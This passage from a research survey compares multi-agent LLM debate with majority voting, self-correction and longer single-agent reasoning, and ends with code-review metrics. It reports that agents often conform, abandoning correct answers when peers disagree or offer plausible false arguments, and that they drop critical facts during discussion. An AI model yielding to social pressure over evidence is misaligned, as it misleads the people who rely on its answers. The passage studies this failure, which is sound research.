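The biography scores are the share of checkable claims that a reference article supports. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three short-answer tests with room for improvement. Voting gained about as much as debate on GSM8K and MMLU, and it beat debate by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

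Debate and the vote generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. A ratio of 3.4 is too high for debaters that read only the latest replies, since the first formula allows at most 2.3. It fits the second formula if output makes up about 80% of a sample's tokens. With the same total tokens as debate, the vote would have had about 31 samples instead of nine.

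Some results differ greatly from the averages. Mistral-7B answered 43% of the GSM8K questions correctly alone, 40% by vote and 55% in debate. Voting can't help when a model's most common answer is wrong, so debate had a chance to do better here. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same model scored 31% by vote and 20% in debate.

Ferreira and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in ten teams of different models. Average accuracy was 84.6% before any exchange and 87.2% after one. It stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over three more exchanges. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and ended at 78.6%, slightly below its starting value.

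Personas made debate worse. The researchers wrote 50 extreme personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans and a Soviet-era bureaucrat, and gave each model the most varied team they could find. Teams with nearly identical personas did even worse, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K and 7.3 points below it on CommonsenseQA. The harm therefore seems to come from playing a role at all, rather than from the characters being too different to build on one another's arguments, as the researchers first suspected. The harm was smaller for more capable models.

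Debate may do better than voting when the agents' roles suit the questions. When Choi and colleagues included a doctor and a psychologist in a team answering medical questions, the team scored 84.2% by debate and 82.4% by vote. On the math problems in GSM8K, a team that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% by debate and 93.7% by vote.

### Two errors that distorted the comparison

Debate trailed voting by 0.06 points in one of Ferreira and colleagues' main comparisons after the researchers fixed a technical fault that had widened the gap to 1.84 points. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a debate transcript grows every round. Five models that write long chains of reasoning filled their windows and returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. In seven-agent debates with one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, at least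 93% of the final answers were empty on three tasks. The researchers fixed the fault by repeating the affected runs with a larger window.

A second fault favoured debate. The software set thinking limits by model name, but it failed to recognise eight reasoning models and gave them 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. Independent samples often ran out of tokens partway through a derivation, while debaters could finish sooner by building on their peers' answers. With this lower limit, debate led voting by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a lead that was not statistically significant. With the limit corrected, voting scored 54.9% and debate 54.3%.

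These errors were as large as many of the differences other researchers report between debate and voting. A published gap of two or three points in either direction is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers checked for truncated answers.

### Voting on the debaters' first answers

Choi and colleagues used a control that always uses less compute than the debate. They had five agents answer, took a majority vote, and then let the same agents debate. Across seven benchmarks and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a single agent averaged 67.0%, the vote 74.7%, and the debate 71.5% after two rounds. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, where the vote and the debate scored almost the same.

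About two-thirds of the vote's 3.1-point lead comes from the arithmetic test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% there by vote and 76% after two rounds of debate, and a third round reduced its score to 67%. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% by vote and 73.4% by debate, while the vote still leads by 2.5 points with Llama. The experiment shows that debate can make a good set of first answers much worse, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

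Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, including this one, that together tested 516 multi-agent configurations. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they lost their lead when compared with a baseline that used several samples. The multi-agent systems trailed all sampled or budget-matched baselines by 4.2 points on average. They trailed the budget-matched baselines alone, which came from only two studies, by 1.2 points.

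The audit is not a representative sample of the literature, because six of its nine studies are sceptical audits and one paper supplies 180 of the configurations. But papers that introduce a method may be biased in its favour. One team reported that its multi-agent method beat its chosen baselines by 8.9 points, and in a later audit the same method trailed by 2.4 points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. The debate scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000. Given the margin of error, debate could still be up to 3.5 points more accurate. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, which is a clearer difference than the one in accuracy. Agreement after a debate was therefore a poorer sign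 of correctness than agreement among independent answers.

### Self-correction and longer thinking

A system can also spend its budget on having each agent check its own work. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer and revise over three rounds, followed by a vote. Before revising, the agents read their peers' reasoning in one condition, only their own previous answers in another, and reasoning about unrelated problems in a third.

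Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with self-correction and 60.7% with debate on MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult university subjects. Ministral-3-8B had the largest gap, scoring 48.3% with self-correction and 20.7% with debate on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones. Both differences for Llama-3.1-8B were within the margin of error. Debate always used more than twice as many tokens as self-correction, and up to 3.4 times as many.

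This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that self-correction sharply reduced accuracy, but they tested a single agent, while Bertalanič and Fortuna took a vote among ten. The software may also have handicapped debate by cutting each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens. Even so, Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard after reading reasoning about unrelated problems and 58.8% after reading its peers' work on the problem it was solving. The unrelated text may have contained useful examples of arithmetic.

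Another alternative to debate is to let one agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two on questions that require several linked facts, with equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The single agent had the whole allowance, while in the debate two agents shared it, answered, and criticised each other before another model call chose the final answer.

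| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

The averages cover four models and two benchmarks. At the lowest limit, neither system could reason usefully. At higher limits, debate gradually caught up as both systems levelled off, and debate was the most consistently strong of the five multi-agent designs tested.

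Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MuSiQue benchmark, where it scored 47.0% at a limit of 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. However, a single Gemini call tended to stop reasoning long before it reached the limit. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%. Much of debate's lead may therefore have come from getting the model to use more of the tokens available.

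Nguyen and colleagues tested the stricter limit from their theory, in which reading and reasoning share one window of tokens. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window size and group size, while debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. Voting's lead was largest in small windows and nearly disappeared in large ones. Their experiment and Tran and Kiela's suggest that a large token budget removes most of debate's disadvantage but does not give it a clear lead.

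### Evidence in favour of exchanging text

The strongest evidence for exchange comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many settings of each method. A single answer scored 64.3%, a vote over ten answers 68.7%, and a debate among four agents over two rounds 70.0%. The best score, 71.4%, came from mixture-of-agents. In this design, several agents answer the question, each later layer of agents improves on the previous layer's answers, and a final call combines them. Unlike debaters in a long conversation, these agents read only the previous layer's answers.

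Wunderlich and colleagues measured budgets in estimated computing time. Hardware can process a whole prompt in one pass, but it has to load the model's weights again for every token it generates. On the hardware they assumed, generating a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, so the extra reading in a debate adds little time. This measure suits someone who runs the model on their own machines and cares mainly about speed, but it understates the burden of the extra reading for someone who pays by the token or has a small context window.

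The differences are also small. Debate led voting by 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers chose the best setting for each method using the same questions on which they then compared the methods. This gave debate and mixture-of-agents more chances of a lucky high score than voting, because both the number of agents and the number of rounds or layers can be adjusted. However, voting had stopped improving at around ten samples, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap. Mixture-of-agents also did well on a second benchmark.

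Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite for mixture-of-agents, which scored 7.2 points below voting on MMLU-Pro when both used the same total number of tokens. He used a model about a ninth the size of the one in the earlier study and only two layers of agents, so matching total tokens may not be the main reason the results differ.

Wunderlich and colleagues agree with Ferreira and colleagues about the number of rounds. Their best debates always had two rounds, and adding agents helped more reliably than adding rounds. They recommend plain voting when the budget is at most three times the computation needed for one answer. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between debate and voting, since a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate than any method using the 8-billion-parameter one, even when the small model used more computation.

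### Agents that act over many steps

Most of these benchmarks ask for one answer to a fixed question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested agents that browse the web, analyse finances, plan in a game and use other tools. It compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same.

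The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a problem, a team with a central coordinator improved on a single agent by 80.8% (a relative change, not percentage points). In game planning, where each step depends on the previous ones, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that exchanged messages directly, the design closest to debate, gained 9.2% in web browsing.

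In their introduction, Kim and colleagues say that extra agents bring negative returns on tasks where a single agent already exceeds 45% accuracy. In their abstract, they claim only "diminishing returns" above a certain level of performance. The statistical model behind these patterns explains about 37% of the variation in results, so 45% is at most a rough guide for tasks of this kind. The theory of corrective and harmful flips also gives no reason to expect one threshold for every task. But if the general pattern holds, teams will help less as single agents improve.

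### Teams of different models

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, a team of different models seems an obvious remedy. Researchers often cite *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) for this view. In its subtitle, Zhang, Cui and colleagues urge the field to "embrace model heterogeneity". Ferreira and colleagues write that, of the explanations for debate's gains in earlier work, mixing models had the most consistently positive results, and they tested it with 80 teams of three models each.

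Mixed teams often did much better than their members, and in 19 cases a team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least ten points. In those cases debate gained 13.5 points over the best member, but a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models gained 16.4. Across all 80 teams and four tasks, debate trailed the vote by 1.04 points, and by 0.93 when the researchers repeated the experiment with new questions. Comparing a mixed team only with a single model can therefore make debate look successful even when a vote among the same models does better.

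There were exceptions. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate than with voting. Five-agent teams made from four models, with the weakest model used twice, gained 2.8 points on MMLU but lost 1.25 on GSM8K. Chance could produce a few such results among so many comparisons, although the strong teams' gain may also suggest that capable models make better use of one another's arguments.

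Mixing models doesn't always improve a vote either. The reason lies in how errors line up, which Nguyen and colleagues describe with two quantities. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent is right, and $c$ the chance that a wrong agent gives the most popular wrong answer. The right answer is more common than any wrong one when

$$\beta > (1-\beta)\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \beta > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

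If a question has four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, $c = 1/3$, and a large group of independent voters will choose correctly if each is right more than 25% of the time. If every error falls on the same wrong option, $c = 1$ and the threshold rises to 50%. A large group whose voters are each right 40% of the time would therefore choose correctly in the first case but not in the second.

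Adding a model that tends to choose different wrong answers can lower $c$. But if the new model is weaker, it also lowers $\beta$, which may cancel the benefit. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the agents' correctness fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment, a mixture of three large and two small models scored 67.5%, while a system with only the three large ones scored 70.1%. Mixing is most promising when the models are about equally accurate and tend to choose different wrong answers.

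### Dividing the evidence among agents

Discussion should have its clearest advantage when each agent knows something the others do not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task modelled on the "hidden profile" experiments that psychologists use to study human groups. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. A single agent that saw all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using fewer than 800 tokens.

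When the evidence was divided among the agents, debate scored 18.2% and used about 23,600 tokens. A vote among five agents with the same partial views scored 7.7%, and a vote over 30 such answers, which used nearly the same number of tokens as the debate, scored 1.0%. More votes made the result worse because the shared evidence led most agents to the same wrong candidate. Debate beat both votes, but all three scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing.

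As a placebo, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each peer's message with one from a different problem, and accuracy rose to 24.8%, even though only the real messages could contain the missing evidence. When all four peers named the wrong candidate, an agent that had also chosen it changed its answer 4.4% of the time in a real debate, but 63.0% of the time with placebo messages. The placebo probably helped by breaking up agreement on wrong answers, which left the agents choosing almost at random.

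The agents also shared little of what they knew. In 94% of problems, at least one agent left out some of its private criteria. The test used one small model and an artificial task, and a more capable model might share evidence better. But it shows that agents given different information may not combine it, even when they beat a vote.

### From short answers to long reviews

Accuracy on short questions doesn't show whether criticism makes a code review or risk report more complete, corrects its weakest claims or only makes it longer. Some findings in such a document may be right and others wrong or trivial, and it may still omit the most serious fault. Two good reviews can also have few findings in common.

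The experiments on longer text are hard to interpret for related reasons. Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of news articles and found that the summaries' scores changed little over three rounds. But the scores were based on how many words and phrases each summary shared with a reference summary, so correcting a fact can leave the score almost unchanged.

In the biography test, Ferreira and colleagues checked individual claims. Independent writing scored 64.6% and debate 55.6%, but the first score pools claims from nine biographies per person and the second from only three. The test did not require combining the nine into a single text. The score also doesn't count omissions, so a model could do well by writing only what it was sure of. The language models that judged the claims often disagreed, especially when they came from different companies.

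For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a baseline without voting, in which several agents write independent drafts and one further model call reads them all and produces the final version. If multi-round review can't beat this baseline with the same number of tokens, the repeated criticism has added nothing beyond what a single merge provides.

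## How agents change their positions during a debate

A final score doesn't show why an agent changed its answer. The agent may have learned something from its peers, given in to them, or changed its answer only because the software prompted it again. To tell these apart, researchers have to record each agent's answers before and after the exchange, and also check whether the agent changes its answer when prompted again with nothing new to read.

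### Asking again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. The researchers used 1,040 of these, for a total of 5,200 agent-question pairs. They then ran three versions of a second round, all starting from the same first answers. In one, agents reconsidered alone. In another, they saw their four peers' answers, and in the third, they also saw the peers' reasoning.

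| Second round | Agents that changed their answer | Accuracy of individual agents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Peers' answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Before the second round, 36.9% of the agents' answers to these questions were right.

Not every change in the second row can be credited to the peers, because 55.1% of the agents that changed after seeing their peers' answers also changed when they saw none (the first row), though not always to the same answer. To isolate the peers' effect, Hao and colleagues took the 3,277 pairs in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 29.3% of these, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. They call this strict conformity, since the agent had read no argument for the new answer. In another 487 pairs, the agent switched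 to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning.

The 29.3% is probably a little too high, because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and some that kept their answer might have changed it in another call. The number of changes also depends on the wording of the request. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

How often agents change their answers depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change. Counting only the changes during debate would have wrongly suggested that the peers made it more likely to change.

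Individual GPT-4o agents were 3.7 points more accurate after reading their peers' reasoning in a debate than after reconsidering alone, but the majority vote scored 77.35% across all 4,900 questions either way. Relative to reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 wrong majority answers and made 107 correct ones wrong. It also used 57% more tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found no advantage for debate over having agents revise separately and then vote.

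### Whether right answers persuade more easily

In Hao and colleagues' results, 349 of the 960 cases of strict conformity corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The small gap between corrections and new mistakes may understate how much more easily right answers persuade agents than wrong ones, because an agent can't adopt the right answer from its peers if none of them has it. This was true for 49.2% of the wrong agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone.

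A fairer comparison leaves those agents out and matches right and wrong agents by how many peers share their answer.

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer, peers' answers only | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, peers' answers only | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer, with reasoning | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, with reasoning |
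|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

With the same mix of peer support, wrong agents that saw only their peers' answers switched to the right answer 33.1% of the time, and right agents switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. Right answers were more persuasive by about eight or nine percentage points in both cases. Reading the reasoning made agents more likely to change their answers, but not noticeably better at choosing the right one. An agent that was alone in having the right answer nearly always gave it up after reading its peers' reasoning.

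These rates vary so much with peer support that a threshold based on fixed flip rates is only a rough guide. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had answered incorrectly and controlled what each agent's four peers answered. The agents' accuracy was then 5.6% when no peer gave the right answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did.

Bad arguments can also persuade agents. Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it had earlier given the right answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no argument, 78.2% when the peer added general text that didn't help solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible false argument. These rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.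 Given the same material, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer 20.0% of the time when the peer gave no argument, 11.8% with the general text, and 37.2% with the false argument. The false argument was again the most persuasive, but the general text seems to have made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more resistant.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Ten different teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each debated for two rounds. Compared with a vote on the agents' first answers, debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest loss was 12 points on MMLU, for a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents. As in the GPT-4o experiment, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared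 it.

Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone, so an unknown number of their harmful flips would have happened without peers. Starting accuracy also differed between the studies. Hao and colleagues' agents began with few right answers to lose, while Wynn and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini team began at 81.4% on MMLU. But starting accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because three Mistral agents fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on the same test. Weak models may be poor judges of one another's arguments.

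Wynn and colleagues also tried telling agents they would receive a payoff for each right answer, in case they were agreeing out of a trained habit of pleasing others. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. An agent that can't tell which answer is right can't act on that incentive, whatever its motive for agreeing.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles, which make each change of position easier to follow. Every character in these puzzles is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Three or four agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer after each discussion. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time for Gemini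 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and as low as 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These corrections were rare, but they had the strongest positive link to the team's final accuracy.

Despite this pressure to conform, the share of puzzles that the teams solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The procedure made agents return to every character in turn, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much agents would have improved by doing this without debating. The task also suits debate unusually well, because an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements. On a question about law or history, an agent often has nothing comparable to check an answer against.

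### What agents say and what they choose

None of these experiments shows whether an agent that voices disagreement also holds a different view. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied this with 50 survey questions on political and social issues, which have no right answer. Two or three agents first chose an option and wrote a short statement of their position, then replied to one another. Some committees had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some had three different GPT-5.6 models, and some had Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from different developers. For each reply, the software gave the agent a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction.

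Qian measured the same debates in five ways.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How far the agent reports agreeing with its peer | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| How far the text agrees, as rated by an outside model | Same rating as the agent's own in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Whether the agent's option changes after a turn | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
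| Probability of the option the agent already holds | Rose by 3.4 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Inkling between turns |
| Whether the last option matches the first | Same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The instruction strongly affected what agents wrote but had little effect on the answers they chose. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under a hostile instruction, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but attacked two of the reasons Inkling gave for it, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling gave up that claim, but neither agent changed its answer.

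Open opposition didn't change many choices either. When Qian secretly told one agent to argue against its peer, strong agreement in the peer's replies fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the peer changed its option in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. An explicit concession was a better sign of a real change. When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it switched every time in the committees of OpenAI models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though there were only 16 to 20 such cases in each group.

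Agents may settle on an answer as soon as they have stated it. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the conversation. Qian measured both probabilities with the model's reasoning switched off, so part of the increase may have occurred because Qwen could read the reasons it had written earlier. The increase was still far larger than any typical effect of a peer's reply.

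About half of Hao and colleagues' agents changed their answers in debate, compared with fewer than 8% of Qian's. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Hao and colleagues counted only questions on which the agents had disagreed, while Qian did not require initial disagreement, and agents that already agree have little reason to switch. If Hao and colleagues' agents all kept their answers on the remaining questions, the rate across the full set would be about 11%.

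The tasks also differed, since a peer can point out a mistake in a calculation, but an opinion about education may not contain one. Qian's agents were newer models that reasoned before each reply and could read their own earlier statements, which probably made them more stable than GPT-4o. The two results are compatible, and neither gives a general rate at which agents change position during debate. Qian did not measure how often agents would choose a different option if asked again alone, so peers may not have caused all of the few changes in that study.

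### Facts that disappear from the discussion

An agent can keep its conclusion while dropping the facts behind it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 issues from news articles. They used GPT-5 to break each case into short factual statements and to mark those that could change a reader's judgement if left out. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77% of the time. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer of yes or no, and the group then talked for three rounds.

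By the end of the debate, 22% to 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's latest message, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read whose messages. Over the same rounds, the agents' answers converged. The agents would have dropped some facts even without interaction, because models tend to shorten what they repeat. But on the news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds without interaction and 67.8% in full discussion.

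The lost facts are still in the earlier messages, and an agent might recall them if asked. The loss matters most to a person or later agent who sees only the closing statements. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would give a misleading picture of 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news issues, up from 31.0% and 33.9% after one round. The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones, so exceptions and details were the most likely to be lost.

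Wan and colleagues assigned the agents' opening positions. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce a match about half the time. Some agents may therefore have drifted back to the view they would have held without the assignment, so the growing agreement doesn't necessarily show that they weighed the evidence.

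Wan and colleagues also tested clearer dilemmas, selected because a single model had judged them correctly when given all the facts, and 19.2% of the discussions ended with the wrong judgement. They attribute this to lost facts, but Hao and colleagues' control shows that a model asked again changes some of its answers even without peers. The 19.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these discussions that caused a wrong judgement.

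Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers further apart but barely affected how many facts survived. On the news issues, a team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a team of three OpenAI models kept 35.7%. Most of the mixed team's advantage probably came from including models that drop fewer facts. Fully connected teams that used only one of the mixed team's three models kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5%, and their average of 56.2% was only slightly below the mixed team's result.

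### How the protocol shapes convergence

The rules of a debate affect how quickly agents agree, and sometimes whether they can reach a decision. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Under the consensus rules, agents improved a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them accepted it, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, several answers could remain under consideration until the agents voted.

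Agents deciding by consensus took an average of 1.42 rounds, which shows how quickly they accept a shared answer when the rules let them. Voting took an average of 3.38 rounds, but agents couldn't vote until they had talked for three rounds, so the difference doesn't show that voting slows agreement. The agents' willingness to agree was a problem under approval voting, which lets an agent endorse as many answers as it likes. Many agents endorsed every answer, and 59% of these debates ended without a decision.

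Kaesberg and colleagues report that voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. The reasoning figure averages leads of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The murder mystery lead arose largely because the small Llama 3 8B model failed to follow the prompts under the consensus rules, and the lead disappeared with the 70B version. The reading comprehension result is therefore the main support for the recommendation to use voting on reasoning tasks.

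Results from two changes to the debate format support keeping agents apart for longer. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own draft before reading anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when agents saw only the previous round's solutions and could not discuss them. Adding rounds of ordinary discussion slightly lowered accuracy, apart from an unexplained jump at round ten.

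Reading the discussion also made agents less critical of its result. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents on StrategyQA whether to challenge the final answer, those that could see the earlier messages challenged it about 60% less often than those that saw only the answer. A model that audits a debate might likewise be more sceptical if it forms its own view before reading the transcript.

Some measures of convergence can rise even when nobody has changed position. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three different models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation. The score for consensus is

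$$1-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{final}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{first}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the agents' forecasts in a round. Zargari Marandi sets any negative value to zero. The average score was 0.647 when a judge model ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. It was 0.434 when agents could read messages from the current round, 0.359 when they could read only the previous round's, and 0.325 when they read nothing from their peers.

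The last figure shows that the score means little by itself. Random variation makes forecasts spread out in some runs and converge in others, but negative values are counted as zero, so the average still looks like movement towards consensus. Neither of the two ordinary debate protocols differed significantly from no interaction.

Silencing an agent could also raise the score without changing any agent's forecast. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 points of inflation. If the third agent drops out and the others repeat their forecasts, the score is above 0.9. The judge-led protocol may also have changed some forecasts, but Zargari Marandi's experiment can't separate the two effects and did not measure the forecasts' accuracy.

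### Agreement and confidence as signs of correctness

Agreement between agents is most informative before they have read one another's work. Based on Hao and colleagues' counts, about 85% of first answers were right when all five copies of GPT-4o agreed, compared with 37% when they disagreed. Once agents exchange messages, agreement can also come from conformity, which would help explain why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debaters were so often unanimous and wrong. A system can preserve the more informative initial agreement by storing the first answers separately, which requires no extra model calls.

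Early disagreement can therefore identify questions that need more work. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, teams that began without a clear majority ended up agreeing less but scored about 8.5 points higher than the researchers' statistical model would otherwise predict. The link may not be causal and may not hold outside logic puzzles. Objections that an agent was instructed to make are weaker evidence of a problem, since Qian could produce them on request.

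An agent's confidence is some indication of how good its argument is, but a weaker one when the agent is a critic. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one GPT-4o-mini agent argue for an essay's score and another criticise that argument. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the tokens each agent wrote, and had GPT-5 mini rate the reasoning and flag serious failures such as invented evidence. Given a failed argument and a sound one picked at random, these probabilities would correctly identify the failed one about 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing.

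Even these figures may be optimistic, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest. They also compared confidence only with another model's ratings, not with the accuracy of the final essay scores. Wu and colleagues measured correctness and found that showing agents one another's stated confidence did not significantly affect it.

Hao and colleagues tried to prevent harmful flips using signals from the first answers, including the agents' confidence and how many peers agreed. These signals predicted fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but much less well which of those flips would be harmful. When the researchers told the 20% of agents most likely to flip to think independently, harmful flips fell, but so did corrective ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. Blocking only the harmful flips would require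 an outside check on the answers.

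## Experiments on writing and reviewing code

Code often comes with an outside check that could block harmful flips. Software can run a program and compare its output with the right one, and a critic can point to the faulty line for another agent or a person to inspect. But a code review is harder to score than a quiz answer because it is a list of findings, which can leave out real faults and include ones that don't exist. Another round of criticism may reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

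### Missed bugs and false alarms

Researchers usually score a review by its precision, which is the share of reported faults that are real, and its recall, which is the share of real faults that the reviewer reported. The F1 score combines the two. If a review has $TP$ correct findings, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed faults, then

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

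Suppose a program has five faults and a reviewer reports eight, of which three are real. Precision is 37.5%, recall 60% and F1 46%. If a second round adds one real fault and four false alarms, recall rises to 80% but F1 drops to 44%. Whether the longer review is worse depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Finding a security hole may justify reading four more false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common faults are. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication study on short functions, estimates that 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code if one program in ten were faulty, but 12.1% if three in ten were. The reviewers' error rates are the same in both cases. A benchmark of mostly faulty code therefore overstates how precise a reviewer would be on ordinary code.

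Researchers also have to decide which of a model's findings are real. Many benchmarks compare the model's comments with those of human reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, argue that this is misleading because human comments include trivial complaints and leave out valid ones. Other researchers plant errors in the code, but this method counts any genuine fault that nobody planted as a false alarm.

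### Adversarial Review against simpler methods

Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review is the most detailed test of whether an exchange between reviewers improves code. A reviewer and a critic settle their review in an inner loop while the code is frozen, and a main agent edits the code in an outer loop. The freeze stops the agents from rewriting the code while they disagree about what is wrong with it. It also let Qiu and Gill test the inner loop separately as a way of writing reviews.

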